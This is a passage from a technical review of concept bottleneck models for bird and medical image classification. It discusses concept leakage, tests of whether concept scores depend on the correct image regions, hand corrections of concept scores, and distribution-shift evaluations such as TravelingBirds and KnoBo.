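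In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the vote marks as absent, which can happen when males and females differ. In the rest, the worker did not see a feature that the vote marks as present, often because of the bird's pose or because something blocked the view. Some labels are wrong. For example, the worker recorded features of the body and tail for one photograph that shows only a head.

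A concept predictor that reproduced the workers' labels for each photograph would match the species labels about 82% of the time, differing on about 20 of the 112 concepts. The standard CBM and the CEM in the audit matched them about 95% of the time, differing on about 6. A model that recognises the species can infer all 112 values from it, including those for parts not visible in the photograph. Some of the workers' 20 differences are mistakes that a better observer would avoid, but mistakes would have to account for more than two thirds of them to explain a score of 95%.

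Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the concepts identify a bird when people supply the concept values. They gave the workers' labels for each photograph to three kinds of classifier, and the best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time. Common CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. The 37.5% is a rough reference point that a network can exceed, because the workers' labels contain errors and a network can also use shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

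One comparison in the audit avoids part of this difficulty. When a standard CBM was trained on the per-image labels, its concept scores identified species with 57% accuracy, about 20 points higher than the labels themselves did. Yet the model predicted those labels poorly, with an AUC (the chance that it scores a present concept above an absent one) of 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Networks can average out errors in their training labels, so some of the 20-point gain may be legitimate. But scores that follow the named features so loosely seem unlikely to identify species this well without other cues.

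### How much of the answer the scores explain

In the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers could come from its visible concept scores. They trained a linear probe to predict the species from those scores alone, then subtracted the probe's accuracy from the model's. They call the difference the bypass gap.

| Model and training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Bypass gap | Probe on rounded scores |
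|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, species labels | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 points | 69.5% |
| Standard CBM, species labels | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 points | 68.5% |
| CEM, per-image labels | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 points | 38.8% |
| Standard CBM, per-image labels | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 point | 52.1% |

When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the CEM's concept vectors, it reached 75.0% accuracy with species labels and 68.6% with per-image labels, close to the CEM's own accuracy. So the probe was strong enough, and the vectors contained information that the scores lacked. A standard CBM predicts the label from its scores alone, so its smaller gap probably comes from differences between the probe and the label predictor. Saralajew and colleagues accept that these differences may explain part of that gap.

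The last column shows that rounding the scores to yes or no, the remedy for leakage discussed earlier, did little for models trained on species labels. It lowered the probe's accuracy by less than a point. The yes-or-no values together already encode the species, so the finer digits add little.

### Shrinking the view

A concept predictor usually has access to the whole photograph. To find out how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues trained BagNets, networks in which each value depends only on a small square of the image, called the receptive field. They used squares 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide, and compared these models with ResNet50, a standard network whose receptive field covers most or all of the image.

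Each model compares every position in the image with a learned vector for a concept and uses the best match as that concept's score. The models were trained only on concept labels, so training did not directly reward them for identifying species. A linear probe then predicted the species from the concept scores.

| Receptive field | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
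| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside a small patch. Some of that information is legitimate, since a 9-pixel square cannot contain the shape of a wing or a pattern of stripes. They chose the 33-pixel version for further tests because it was the most local version that still predicted concepts reliably. Its 43% roughly matches the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. With per-image labels, the same design reached only 25%.

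Training the 33-pixel model to predict species as well raised its figure from 43% to 55% and lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The species labels still changed what the concept scores measured, even with the model's view limited.

The size of a network's internal values also affects concept scores. In a standard CBM, a raw concept score is ‖w‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ, where g is the vector that represents the image, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. The angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but a longer g makes all the scores more extreme. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths at 1 in a separate experiment, concept accuracy hardly changed, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They take this to mean that length carries information about the species. Fixing the lengths also makes it hard for one vector to match several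 different concepts, which may explain some of the drop.

### Heads in place of wings

Each score in the 33-pixel model comes from one known square, so finding that square doesn't require a saliency map. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the square was within about 34 pixels of the right body part. They counted only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present and whose body part was visible.

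| Part that the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all birds of a species shared the same concept labels, the model mostly used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is a good clue to the species, which determined the labels. Labeling each image separately weakened this shortcut because two birds with identical heads could then have different labels. It helped little with concepts about tails and legs, which are small and often at the edge of the bird.

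In a stricter test, the researchers took pairs of concepts that describe different parts in the same way, such as a white belly and a white back, and checked whether each score peaked nearer to its own part. Guessing would give 50%. The model trained on species labels got 52%, and the one trained on per-image labels got 57%.

These figures apply to the specially restricted model. Saralajew and colleagues could not run the test on a standard CBM or a CEM, because their scores do not come from identifiable squares. A model that can use the whole image has at least as much opportunity to rely on heads as one with a narrow view, but these figures do not show whether it does.

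They could, however, hide parts of the image from a CEM. They blurred the part that each concept describes and compared the effect with blurring a random area or an unrelated part. The restricted model's scores fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than with a random blur. The CEM's scores fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than with a random blur and 0.003 more than with an unrelated part. The two models' drops are not directly comparable, because the restricted model's scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the models also differ in their networks and image preparation. But the comparisons within each model show that the restricted model responds to the loss of the relevant part and the CEM barely does.

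Even so, blurring the relevant part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change. The restricted model's average combines a drop of 0.755 in its scores for head concepts when the head was blurred with a drop of only 0.135 in its scores for other concepts when their own part was blurred.

Saralajew and colleagues cite a similar result from *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), in which the concept scores of CBMs with automatically generated concepts kept 87% to 90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted. That paper trains a model to tie concepts to regions. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird concept to a body part in advance, so that a wing concept has to use features from the wing area. This should prevent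 the model from scoring a wing concept based on the head, provided that the features describe only the wing area. But the features come from DINO, an existing image network in which the values for one patch can also reflect the rest of the picture.

Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their audit. It covers one dataset with noisy labels, and they did not test every combination of design choices. Swapping ResNet50 for BagNet may also change more than the receptive field, so the fall from 72% to 16% cannot be attributed entirely to the smaller receptive field. They want developers to find out where a model's accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts, but they do not claim that every cue beyond the named concepts is a defect.

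### When the concepts vary and the labels are right

Most of this evidence comes from CUB, so the problem might be its bird labels rather than CBMs. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested that possibility in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, using several datasets of 10,000 artificial images each. Each image shows three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the cards, and the answer is the hand's rank in three-card poker. Every label is correct, and every labelled card is visible.

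In one dataset, the cards are random. In another, the researchers balanced the hands, which makes some cards appear together more often than others. A third copies the structure of the CUB labels by giving every hand of a given rank the same three cards. A straight flush, for example, is always the two, three and four of hearts.

The CBMs identified the cards with more than 99.9% accuracy on all three datasets, but their saliency maps differed. Furby and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. The share was between 70% and 80% for most concepts in the first two datasets, and between 30% and 40% for an ordinary network trained without concept labels, which is roughly what an even spread over three cards would give.

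In the third dataset, most concepts had a low share. The two, three and four of hearts always appear together, so the model cannot learn from the labels which is which. This is the same problem as with the two knee signs that always coincide, but in a trained network. The model did locate the four of clubs, which appears in two hands with different cards. Results on the second dataset show that concepts need not be fully independent, as long as they appear in enough different combinations.

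The maps came from LRP, which still showed a bird's outline in a network with random weights, so they may not reflect what the model learned. The comparison with the ordinary network partly reduces this concern, because LRP gave a clearly different result for that network, which had not learned the concepts.

Results on real X-rays were less convincing. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on CheXpert, a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays, using 13 observations such as "fracture" and "edema" as concepts. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports. The models predicted the concepts with about 75% accuracy. The researchers compared the models' relevance maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around each abnormality. Even for the best concept, on average just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline.

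They also made restricted versions of the data where the concepts always occurred in the same combination. The maps for those versions highlighted much the same area for every concept. The maps for the full data, where the combinations varied more, differed between concepts but weren't always correct. The restricted versions scored better on some concepts, including lung opacity, probably because the shared area happened to overlap the right outline.

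The card experiment does not seem to have been directly replicated, but Raman and colleagues' results on artificial shapes come close, and they don't depend on saliency maps. Each position in these images holds either a square or a triangle, chosen independently of the others. Hiding a shape changed a standard CBM's scores for it by 0.50 on average, about as much as one could expect when the alternatives are equally likely. Hiding a different shape changed them by only 0.05. A CEM trained on the same images did much worse. Hiding the shape itself changed its scores by 0.38, and hiding a different shape changed them by 0.36, so good data may not be enough for every design.

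Raman and colleagues also searched for the changes outside a shape that would alter its score the most. With a seven-layer CBM, they could move the score from one extreme to the other. Changes computed this way are unlikely to occur by chance, but they show that the score does not depend on the shape alone.

Training on data with more combinations of concepts made scores more consistent between images with the same true value, for the shapes, the birds and the everyday scenes, which also supports this explanation. The audit's better results with per-image labels fit it too. Furby and colleagues are probably right that varied data and accurate labels help a lot. Those conditions are easy to create with a deck of cards but much harder in a clinic, where signs of a disease tend to appear together because the disease causes them all.

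### Good evidence for a poor rule

These tests mostly check whether a score depends on the right location, so a model could pass them while using the wrong evidence from that location. A score for "yellow wing" could peak on the wing and fall when the wing is hidden, yet respond to the texture of the feathers rather than their colour. To rule that out, a researcher would have to test how the score responds when only the colour changes.

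Even if every concept score depends on the right part of the input, the label predictor may use the scores incorrectly. In Furby and colleagues' X-ray task, the label is "no findings", which is true when none of 12 abnormalities is present. "Support devices", such as pacemakers, is one of the 13 concepts but not one of the 12 abnormalities, so a correct rule would ignore it. But if patients with devices are more often ill, a label predictor with imperfect scores for the abnormalities can improve its accuracy by counting a device as a sign of illness. The model would then misjudge patients at a clinic that checks pacemakers in people with otherwise normal chests, even if the concept predictor located every pacemaker correctly.

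## What happens when a concept is changed by hand

In an intervention, a person overwrites a CBM's concept score to see how the answer changes. This tests how the model uses the concept's value, whereas tests on the image show how it recognises the concept. Some researchers treat a good response to an intervention as evidence that the model reasons like an expert.

### How to overwrite a score

When a radiologist overwrites a mistaken spur score in the knee model, the other nine scores stay the same, and the image no longer affects the spur score.

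Koh and colleagues could copy annotated values straight into the knee model, because its scores use the same scale as the annotations. The sequential and joint bird models are harder to correct. Their label predictors receive raw scores with no upper or lower limit, where 0 corresponds to a probability of 50% and 1 to a probability of 73%. Entering 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes" would therefore give two uncertain answers. Koh and colleagues instead entered the 95th percentile of each concept's training scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no".

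Koh and colleagues describe this choice as ad hoc, and it is probably weakest for rare attributes. An attribute shared by only ten of the 200 species is present in about 5% of the images. The 95th percentile of its values is therefore near the border between birds with and without it, and may not clearly mean "yes". They also built a joint model whose label predictor receives probabilities. Corrections worked better in that model, but without corrections it misnamed 22.4% of the birds instead of 19.9%.

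The researchers corrected related bird concepts together, such as the possible wing colors, because someone who reports a black wing has also ruled out a red one. They didn't change a concept if the photograph didn't show the relevant part of the bird.

### Corrections from the answer key

The corrections in these experiments came from what Koh and colleagues call an oracle, which looks up a concept's annotated value and enters it. No radiologist or birder took part. Correcting just two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on the 0 to 3 scale. Accuracy on the birds also rose substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected.

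Corrections slightly worsened one knee model, which had a weight of only 0.01 on the concepts and had learned mainly to predict the grade. The independent model did best once the oracle had replaced all ten concept values, which makes sense because its label predictor had trained on true values. For reasons that remain unexplained, corrections helped less when Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, even though the models had been about equally accurate beforehand.

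Most of the annotated knee values came from one radiologist rather than a consensus of several. Koh and colleagues take the results as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but say that showing this would require careful studies with people. The oracle is right by definition, but a working doctor can misread an X-ray or correct the wrong concept.

The oracle may also pass on information about the answer. Many of the "no spurs" values for the knees are zeros based on the grade, so entering one gives the label predictor information about the grade that a radiologist might not have seen on the film. The problem is worse for the birds, since the oracle enters the species' values rather than those of the bird in the photograph.

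### The argument from edits to expert reasoning

In his 2026 paper on leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga argues for using interventions to test a model's reasoning. The test is whether a model given the true concept values gives the same answer an expert would give for those values. In practice, researchers check whether accuracy rises as they correct more concepts. He calls this "an operational test of whether the model correctly uses concepts", and says it can show whether the model's reasoning aligns with that of the experts who annotated the data.

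The test does rule out models that predict the concepts and the answer side by side from the same internal values. The concepts in such a network are only an extra output, so overwriting one leaves the answer unchanged. Koh and colleagues trained networks of this kind, which were slightly more accurate than the standard network on both the knee and bird tasks. A single edit would reveal that the answer does not depend on the concept scores, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

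Other researchers draw a similar conclusion from how much or how steadily accuracy improves. Galliamov and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, one group at a time, and accuracy rose with each group. They say this shows that their models "truly leverage accurate concept information".

### Correct values that lead to wrong answers

An average improvement can hide many new errors. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), edits based on concept labels raised accuracy on the CUB bird dataset from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong. Since the model was right much more often than wrong, the edits introduced roughly one new error for every two they removed.

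Correcting concepts by hand makes some models less accurate overall. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that corrections on CUB helped its own model but reduced the accuracy of two other kinds of concept model, which it attributes to concepts those models had not learned faithfully. The label predictor can also cause the drop, because it learns what the model's own concept scores usually indicate, which may differ from what the concepts' names mean.

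For example, severe narrowing might have a true value of 1 and add 2 points to the grade. If the narrowing detector gives only 0.5 in such cases, the label predictor learns to multiply that score by 4. The model then adds the correct 4 × 0.5 = 2 points. If a doctor corrects the 0.5 to 1, the model adds 4 points, which is more than the full range of the grading scale.

Correcting one concept can also make the answer worse when the model's rule is right, so a worse answer doesn't prove that the rule is bad. Suppose the grade is spurs plus narrowing, and a knee has narrowing but no spurs. The model confuses the two signs and reports spurs but no narrowing, so it still gives the correct grade of 1. If the doctor corrects only the spurs, the grade falls to 0. It returns to 1 once she corrects the narrowing too.

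A bypass can also make the model count a corrected concept twice. For example, the detector might tend to miss spurs on overexposed films, and the label predictor might make up for this by adding a point when an unnamed value inside the model is high, as it is for those films. If a doctor then enters the missed spur, the model adds a point for the spur and still adds the one for overexposure.

### How often partial corrections do harm

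Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of harm in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* by comparing the average penalty for wrong answers before and after a set of corrections. They called the corrections harmful if the penalty rose. They were most interested in what happens when a doctor has corrected only some of the concepts, because she is unlikely to check hundreds of them.

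Their models are hybrid CBMs, which pass unnamed values to the label predictor along with the concept scores. In a small artificial task with five named concepts, they tried all 120 orders in which a person could correct them. When the models had no special training, 84% of these orders included a harmful stage. Orders with a harmful stage were more common when the answer depended more on concepts missing from the list.

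For the bird images, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts each and used labels made for individual images. They trained three models on each list and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In the models with ordinary training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average penalty by 0.0198. A second group of models was also penalized in training for wrong answers when every concept was correct. In these models, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the average penalty slightly, by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the sequences still passed through a harmful stage.

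That figure counts any rise above the starting point, and the largest rise along the way averaged only 0.0054. Random orders also produce some combinations that no doctor would leave in place. But the harm is an average over the bird test images, so it does not come from just a few of them.

The third group of models had an additional penalty for getting worse from one correction to the next. This cut the share of sequences with a harmful stage to 51.4% and the average largest rise to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections was about 78% in all three groups.

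The paper, which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, also proves that a model can come as close as one likes to meeting his two conditions for benign leakage and still have its error rise by an arbitrarily large amount after a correction. The conditions restrict where the model stores information, but not what the label predictor does when a correction creates a combination of values it has never received as input.

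### Noisy images and leakage poisoning

A radiologist may still be able to read a grainy X-ray when the concept predictor fails on it, so her corrections should be especially useful there. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. They trained models on clean images only, then changed as many as a tenth of the colour values in each test image to their maximum or minimum.

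Their results for the birds include a standard CBM and two versions of a post-hoc CBM, one of which has a bypass. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to an already trained network. The table gives the percentage of species named correctly.

| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 71.0 | 98.0 | 14.4 | 98.0 |
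| Post-hoc CBM | 69.0 | 83.5 | 3.8 | 83.8 |
| Post-hoc CBM with bypass | 71.8 | 88.1 | 4.3 | 50.3 |

Once every concept is correct, a clean photograph and its noisy copy have the same concept values, so the large gap in the last row must come from information that reaches the label predictor without passing through the concepts. On clean images, this extra information improved accuracy by a few points, and those results showed no sign of a problem. On noisy images, it took values unlike any in the training data and caused wrong answers where the concepts alone would have given the right ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

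CEMs have the same weakness without a separate bypass, because the vector that a correction selects still comes from the noisy image.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard, that a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from the corrected concepts alone, even on unfamiliar images. Their own model, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector and adds a part that depends on the image. It shrinks the added part when its prediction of the concept is uncertain, which happens more often with noisy images. Of the models designed to make up for missing concepts, MixCEM was the only one that usually met the standard. It cannot help if the noise also hides a concept from the expert, who then has no correction to enter.

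These experiments, which edit a model's concepts, are a good test of whether its answers depend on those concepts alone. The standard CBM passes, since noise makes no difference once all its concepts are correct. But its score of 98% doesn't show that it has learned a principle, because the 112 corrected values are determined by the species.

### A lookup table would pass

A program with no learned rule could store one row of 112 concept values for each of the 200 species, compare a bird's predicted values with every row, and name the species with the most matches. When a person corrects a wrong value, the right species gains a match. Each rival either gains one too, which leaves the gap between them unchanged, or loses one, which shifts the gap in the right species' favor.

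No correction can therefore count against the right species, and accuracy would rise steadily. The program would respond to edits better than most of the models in this section. It would still misidentify a drab female whose true values resemble another species' row, but the usual test never enters such values, because it corrects every bird's values to those of its species.

A table of plumage is perhaps a reasonable account of what a birder knows, since field guides contain something similar. In medicine, the combinations missing from the data matter more. On the X-rays discussed earlier, spurs and narrowing always appear together, so three different rules fit equally well. Correcting every concept on these films still leaves all three rules with perfect scores.

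The rules would give different grades if someone entered narrowing without spurs, but a radiologist would have to say which grade is right. Most experiments don't involve a radiologist. They move the concept scores towards the annotated values and compare the model's answer with the annotated label, so in practice the dataset's annotations take the place of the expert in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition.

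*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses an even weaker kind of edit. Its model turns an image into a caption and classifies the image from that text. For images from the 20 classes with the most errors, the researchers added the top-ranked concept of the correct class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points. Because they chose the concept using the correct answer rather than the image, the edit gives the classifier a hint. A classifier that had only learned to associate each phrase with a class would also improve.

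A developer can at least rule out that just any change to the scores helps. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a control that edits the same number of concepts per image but shuffles which score belongs to which concept. If shuffled edits helped as much as real ones, the improvement would not depend on what the concepts mean. The lookup table would also pass this check, because its answers depend on which values are correct.

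Editing a concept by hand reveals even less about how a model recognises it, because the edit replaces the model's predicted score. A model that infers wing colour from the head will respond to a corrected wing colour just as well as one that uses the wing.

### Training a model for the test

Developers increasingly train their models to respond well to edited concepts. This is sensible if doctors will correct the models, but it makes a good response weaker evidence of how a model works when nobody corrects it.

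Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to name birds, without penalising it for getting concepts wrong. During training, he replaced 22 of its internal values with the true values of 22 concepts and penalised any wrong bird names. The remaining internal values still carried information from the image. The finished network became more accurate as he corrected more concepts, much as a concept bottleneck model does.

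The 22 values had come to follow the concepts to some extent, with an average AUC of 81%, compared with 94% for a CBM trained on the concepts in the usual way. Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as good news because it suggests that such training encourages a network to keep each concept in a known place. It also means that a model can respond well to corrections without being trained to predict the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found the same with MixCEM, which still benefited greatly from corrections after they removed the concept penalty from its training.

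A model may also use its concepts only after somebody edits them. The energy-based CBM that Skirzyński and colleagues tested on robot drawings does this. Editing the concepts of such a model shows how it works once corrected, but most users will see its uncorrected answers.

### Changing the picture instead

Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish correcting a predicted concept from changing the input so that the prediction changes. For instance, someone could digitally enhance the dots on a photograph of a mole until the concept predictor detects them. Changing the input is a harder test because the concept predictor has to detect the change and the label predictor then has to use it correctly.

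A strong test on knee X-rays would start with an image that shows both bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and remove only the spurs. A radiologist who doesn't know which image was edited would grade both. The model's spur score should fall, its narrowing score should stay about the same, and its grade should change by about as much as the radiologist's. Narrowing without spurs is rare in the training data, so a model that had only memorised which grade goes with each combination of signs would be much less likely to pass.

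In *SUB*, the closest study to this, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated 38,400 pictures of birds from 33 CUB species, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator given this description tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. They therefore generated two pictures together, one of the jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. They kept the two similar in the early steps, let them diverge later and discarded the second.

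A separate model selected the clearest tenth of the pictures for each combination of species and attribute. Reviewers then checked 40 pictures for each attribute, and the researchers dropped any attribute that the reviewers confirmed in fewer than 90% of cases. CBMs could not reliably detect the remaining attributes, whether they had trained on labels for each species or for each image. In one example, a CBM gave the jay with the yellow crown the same concept values as an ordinary blue jay, including "blue crown".

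Bader and colleagues conclude that the models infer the concepts from the species. Overwriting the score by hand would not have revealed this failure, because a person would have entered "yellow crown" and the label predictor would have used that value. Some of the errors could come from differences between generated pictures and photographs. To reduce that risk, they used only species that an existing bird classifier always identified correctly from unaltered generated pictures.

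The comparison with people is limited, however. The checkers judged whether an attribute was present and whether the rest of the bird still looked right. The researchers removed attributes that the checkers often rejected, so the high human agreement is partly a result of that selection. The study also tests only concept recognition. Testing the final answer would be difficult because no real species is a blue jay with a yellow crown, and birders might reasonably disagree about what to call it.

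No published study seems to have run the full test with a CBM and working specialists. The robot drawings would allow a version without specialists, because a known formula gives the right answer for every combination of features. The test is harder with knee X-rays because the same disease causes both spurs and narrowing, so an X-ray with one of them erased may look wrong to a radiologist for reasons unrelated to the grade.

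## Tests in which the training correlations no longer hold

Editing a picture, as in the study of blue jays with yellow crowns, tests one feature of one image at a time. Researchers can also assemble a test set in which a cue that was correlated with the right answer in training no longer is. They call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift. The best evidence that CBMs can learn something like principles comes from such tests.

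### What a reversed cue can reveal

Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for everyone with pneumonia and a fixed scanner for everyone else. The visible signs of pneumonia give the right diagnosis for 80% of the X-rays, and the type of scanner gives it for 100%. One model learns to rely on the signs and another on the scanner. A researcher then tests both on equal numbers of sick and healthy people from a clinic that uses its scanners the other way round. The first model still scores 80%, and the second scores 0%.

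Guessing would score 50% on this test, so a model that scores well below that is still following the cue. A model that ignores a cue tends to score lower on data like its training data, because the cue works there.

Passing such a test is evidence only about the cue that the researcher changed. A model that detects collapsed lungs might ignore the scanner but rely on the chest drains used to treat them. It will then pass a test that reverses the link between scanner and diagnosis, as long as drains still appear with collapsed lungs as they did in training. Testing at a new hospital changes many cues at once, but nobody knows exactly which ones, and practices that the two hospitals share, such as the use of drains, stay the same.

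A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For instance, the new scanner might produce blurrier images, making the signs harder to detect.

### Birds in unfamiliar places

Koh and colleagues built the first test of this kind for CBMs, a version of CUB called TravelingBirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. In training, each species always appeared in its own randomly chosen kind of place, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. For the test, they reshuffled the places, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. The table gives the share of birds that each model misnamed, next to its error on the ordinary photographs.

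| Model | Ordinary photographs | Reshuffled places |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The standard network went from best to worst, at least 13 points behind every CBM. Some of the rise in error in all four rows may come from the pasting itself, because unusual images, such as a cut-out bird in a coffee shop, could cause errors whatever the model learned.

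The result fits Koh and colleagues' argument that the background is a weaker cue for a shared concept than for a species. During training, each attribute appeared in front of at least ten kinds of place. If only one species had an attribute, the background would be as strong a cue for that attribute as for the species. A developer who suspects a particular cue can therefore check in advance how many different values of that cue occur with each concept.

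The CBMs were only partly protected and still misnamed almost half the birds. They got about 7% of the concept values wrong, or roughly eight per bird, compared with about 3%, or roughly four per bird, on the ordinary photographs. The concept predictor may have learned to use the background too.

Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and warn against generalising from it. They write that any gain in robustness from a CBM depends on its concepts and on the shift, and that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. For example, if the test birds had been in winter plumage instead of in unfamiliar places, the shift would have changed the concepts, and a CBM might have had no advantage.

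### A bottleneck built from medical texts

Yang and colleagues' KnoBo, which takes its concepts from medical texts, is the best case for the strong claim. The researchers argue that standard image networks start with assumptions that suit photographs but not medical scans. As evidence, they compared raw pixels with the features that untrained networks produce. On everyday photographs, a simple classifier was 31% accurate with one such network's features and 16% with pixels. On X-rays, the figures were 51% and 53%. They propose three steps for supplying the missing assumptions from medical knowledge.

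The first step is to choose the concepts. A search engine looks up each diagnosis in 5.5 million research articles from PubMed and passes the ten best matches to GPT-4. GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions about what is visible in the image, without naming the disease. Each question is then used as a new search query. The researchers collect about 200 questions and keep the 150 that their detectors answer most accurately.

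The second step is to train the detectors. For X-rays, Yang and colleagues use MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with clinical reports. For each concept, a second language model labels 2,000 reports by whether each implies that the concept is present. A simple classifier then learns to predict those labels from the image features. No comparable collection exists for skin lesions, so the skin detectors are trained on 56,590 pictures with descriptions written by GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, instead of by doctors.

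In the third step, a linear label predictor learns how much each concept counts for or against each diagnosis. GPT-4 has assigned every pair an expected sign s, either +1 or −1, and training minimises

(penalty for wrong diagnoses) + average of | tanh(w) − s |

where w is the weight of a concept for a diagnosis and tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. If the expected sign is +1, a weight of 2 costs about 0.04, a weight of 0 costs 1, and a weight of −2 costs about 1.96. The second term thus discourages small weights as well as wrong signs. If it acted alone, every concept would count about equally, and the model would amount to a tally of the signs for and against a disease.

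### Ten reversed correlations

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on ten datasets, each with two possible answers and one cue that predicts the answer in training. In one X-ray dataset, all the training patients with one lung condition are men and all those with another are women, and the test set swaps the sexes. Other datasets do the same with the patient's age, the position used for the X-ray, or the hospital that supplied a picture of a mole.

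One important comparison model learned from the same concept labels as KnoBo but has no bottleneck. Its image network learned to match pictures to KnoBo's concepts, and a linear classifier was then fitted to the network's unnamed features. The table gives accuracy after the reversal, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reversed cue | Ordinary fine-tuned network | Concept labels, no bottleneck | KnoBo |
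|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: sex | 30.9% | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| X-rays: age | 3.2% | 53.8% | 38.8% |
| X-rays: position | 2.7% | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| X-rays: race | 48.2% | 76.4% | 79.0% |
| X-rays: source dataset | 0.1% | 31.8% | 52.3% |
| Skin: sex | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.7% |
| Skin: age | 61.3% | 66.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin: part of the body | 38.3% | 50.2% | 58.8% |
| Skin: skin colour | 59.2% | 73.1% | 75.8% |
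| Skin: hospital | 10.0% | 27.9% | 77.5% |

Yang and colleagues report gains over the fine-tuned network of 41.8% for X-rays and 22.9% for skin lesions, which their tables show are percentage points. Average accuracy on the reversed X-rays more than tripled, from 17.0% to 58.8%. For skin lesions, the summary table gives a rise from 47.6% to 70.5%, but KnoBo's five results average 71.9%, so the gain should probably be 24.3 points.

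KnoBo was less accurate than the fine-tuned network where the cues still worked, at 89.7% against 96.7% for X-rays and 86.0% against 95.6% for skin lesions. As in the scanner example, one would expect this of a model that relies less on the cues. On ten further datasets without a built-in cue, KnoBo was three points more accurate than the fine-tuned network on X-rays and six points less accurate on skin lesions.

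These are large improvements, but an average of 58.8% is not far above guessing. When the researchers reversed the correlation with the patient's age or position, KnoBo scored below 50%, so it was still following those cues to some extent. Its results for sex and race were much better, close to its accuracy before the reversal (88.6% for sex and 84.0% for race).

### Which part of KnoBo does the work

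KnoBo differs from the fine-tuned network in several ways, so the 41.8 points cannot all count as evidence for the bottleneck. The paper includes enough variants to estimate the contributions of the parts. These are the average accuracies on the reversed X-rays:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned network | 17.0% |
| Same network with its features frozen, plus a linear classifier | 30.7% |
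| KnoBo's concepts with a bypass around them | 30.6% |
| KnoBo without the sign penalty | 48.1% |
| KnoBo with similarity scores instead of trained detectors | 51.5% |
| Concept labels, no bottleneck | 55.1% |
| Full KnoBo | 58.8% |

Freezing the features accounts for almost 14 of the 41.8 points without any concepts. A fine-tuned network can adjust all its internal values to use the cue, while a linear classifier can only use existing features. Most of the remaining gain also doesn't require a bottleneck, since the model that only learned from concept labels reaches 55.1%. KnoBo's lead over that model on X-rays comes entirely from the test that reversed the source of the images. On the other four X-ray tests, the model without a bottleneck is slightly ahead on average. But it reaches only 67.0% on ordinary X-rays, against KnoBo's 73.1%, so KnoBo offers the better compromise.

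The sign penalty accounts for more than ten points. Without it, KnoBo falls seven points below the model with no bottleneck. The bottleneck may therefore help mainly because it makes the penalty possible. GPT-4 can judge whether "ground-glass opacity" should count towards an infection, but an unnamed feature has no expected sign. On skin lesions, removing the penalty lowers performance by only a point or two.

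The bypass result is relevant to the second condition, that the answer should depend on the concepts alone. The model in that row is a post-hoc CBM that receives the unnamed image features as well as KnoBo's 150 concepts. It did no better than the frozen network without concepts. A user could have read 150 medically sensible scores while the model based its answer on the patient's sex or the source of the X-ray.

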